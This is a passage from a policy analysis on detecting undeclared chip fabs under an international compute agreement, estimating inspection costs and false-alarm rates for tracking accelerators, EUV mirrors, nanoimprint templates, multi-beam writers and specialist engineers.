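A verifier who missed a fab might still find the data centres that use its chips, although a state could spread the chips over hundreds of sites. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, a million similar processors would need about 1,200 megawatts, 60 to 120 times the load of the small fab that made them. Even at a yield of only 12 good chips per wafer, a year's output would need about 350 megawatts. This method would not work for the smallest fabs, because the 2,500 chips a year from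 one multi-beam writer would need only 3 megawatts.

Examining a chip can also reveal the process that made it. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone and found that SMIC had made its processor with an improved version of its earlier technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). That phone was on public sale, whereas processors from a secret fab would probably stay in guarded data centres. An inspector who obtained one could compare its smallest features with those of known processes. A chip that matched none of them would be good evidence of an undeclared production line, though it would not reveal the line's location.

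### What verifiers would need to add

An agreement that tracks only ASML's machines would repeat the mistake of watching the best technology and ignoring the alternatives. Covering the alternatives would probably be cheap by the standards of arms control. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget at about $150 million in 2022 and its inspections at 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020, which works out to roughly $50,000 an inspection, including laboratories and other overheads.

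The table applies that rate to assumed numbers of visits and adds $200,000 a year for each analyst. No published study has counted the relevant machines or buyers, so its figures for costs and false alarms are rough estimates for a worldwide system.

| Measure | Visits a year | Analysts | Cost a year | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared accelerators | 100 | 5 | $6.0 million | 2–3 a year, mainly research on EUV light |
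| Undulators and wigglers | 20 | 4 | $1.8 million | a few a year, from new research facilities |
| Radio-frequency sources above 30 kW | 50 | 10 | $4.5 million | dozens a year, from broadcasting, radar and industrial heating |
| EUV mirrors | 40 | 4 | $2.8 million | several a year, from inspection machines and telescopes |
| Nanoimprint templates | 20 | 4 | $1.8 million | few for finished templates, perhaps hundreds for blanks |
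| Multi-beam writers | 40 | 2 | $2.4 million | a few a year, from mask shops |
| Contact with experts | none | 12 | $2.4 million | several a year, from ordinary career changes |

The total is about $22 million, or 15 per cent of the IAEA's verification budget. Governments would also face burdens that are harder to quantify, such as interruptions to laboratories and the risk that inspectors see commercial secrets.

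States could declare every electron accelerator above a certain power and accept visits to it. The treaty would have to define power carefully. In a linac, beam power is the electrons' energy multiplied by the current. That formula gives 300 megawatts for Tsinghua's July 2026 ring, because the current includes the same electrons on every lap, but they radiate only about 100 kilowatts. A better measure is the power the machine must keep supplying to the beam, minus any it recovers.

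A limit of 20 kilowatts, for electrons above 200 MeV, would cover the Tsinghua ring, KEK's laser and the simpler laser that could supply a small fab. A limit of 50 kilowatts would miss a version of the Tsinghua ring running at just under half its current, even though it would still produce enough light for the small fab. The 200 MeV threshold would exclude the thousands of accelerators used to treat cancer and sterilise goods, which run at far lower energies.

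Inspectors would follow each beam of light to its end and look for wafers, resist-coating machines and unexplained pipes to other buildings. If 50 accelerators qualified and 5 per cent of them looked suspicious in a given year, two or three would need a longer visit, which is a tolerable number. Prompt access might have settled the confusion over the Beijing synchrotron in 2023. A state would not declare a secret accelerator, but if a tip led inspectors to it, the missing declaration would itself be a violation, and they would not have to prove that the machine printed chips.

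**Accelerator parts.** Finished undulators and superconducting wigglers are the best parts to track, because few customers other than research laboratories want them. Iraq's rough iron castings show how a state could avoid such tracking. It could import ordinary magnets, which makers of motors and wind turbines buy in bulk, and assemble the undulators itself. Declarations would therefore have to cover workshops that build undulators, much as the IAEA's Additional Protocol covers factories that make centrifuges.

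Radio-frequency sources would produce far more false alarms. A threshold of 30 kilowatts would catch the amplifiers for a microbunching ring, but it would catch equipment for television stations and radar as well. If analysts received 40 alerts a year and a secret accelerator existed in one year out of ten, they would follow up about 400 legitimate orders for each one meant for a secret accelerator. An amplifier order would be useful mainly when the same buyer had also ordered wigglers or liquid helium.

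EUV mirrors deserve the closest attention because every EUV source needs them, whether it uses plasma or an accelerator. According to Reuters' sources, the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because its builders have struggled to get optics like those of Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML. A register would number each mirror and track it from the factory until its destruction.

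A register would have to track resales as well as first sales. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a leading Chinese DUV scanner uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. The lenses could have come from the second-hand market. Reuters found that the Shenzhen project was salvaging parts from old ASML machines, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. It also found that an online auction in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. A register would also need access to Chinese mirror makers such as the Changchun institute, whose products never pass through a foreign company.

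Tracking templates would work well only if they wore out quickly, because the small fab would need fewer than 200 long-lasting ones a year. Tracking the quartz blanks would constantly flag ordinary mask shops, so inspectors would do better to register finished templates and the machines that copy them.

Multi-beam writers are easier to track because so few companies make them. It is harder to tell whether a mask shop has used one to write a secret template. Inspectors could check the machine's records for features smaller than any mask needs, but mask shops would object because those records contain their customers' chip designs. Software that reported only the smallest feature size and the writing time might satisfy the shops, but inspectors would need to trust that nobody had altered it.

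The SSMB field is small enough for colleagues to notice who has disappeared. If 5 per cent of the 80 or so people at its first workshop stopped publishing each year because they retired, changed subject or joined a company, there would be about four false alarms a year. Several people leaving one institute at the same time would be more suspicious, particularly if an unidentified buyer had begun ordering the parts they work with.

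Contact with plasma-source and optics engineers would be harder to organise, because there are many more of them and most work for companies. Reuters found that the Shenzhen project favoured recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML, and that European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track former employees. A verification body that kept lists of such engineers would risk treating people as suspects because of where they were born. The body would probably learn more by giving engineers a safe way to come forward, since outsiders came to understand both the Shenzhen machine and Iraq's calutrons when someone who knew the work chose to talk.
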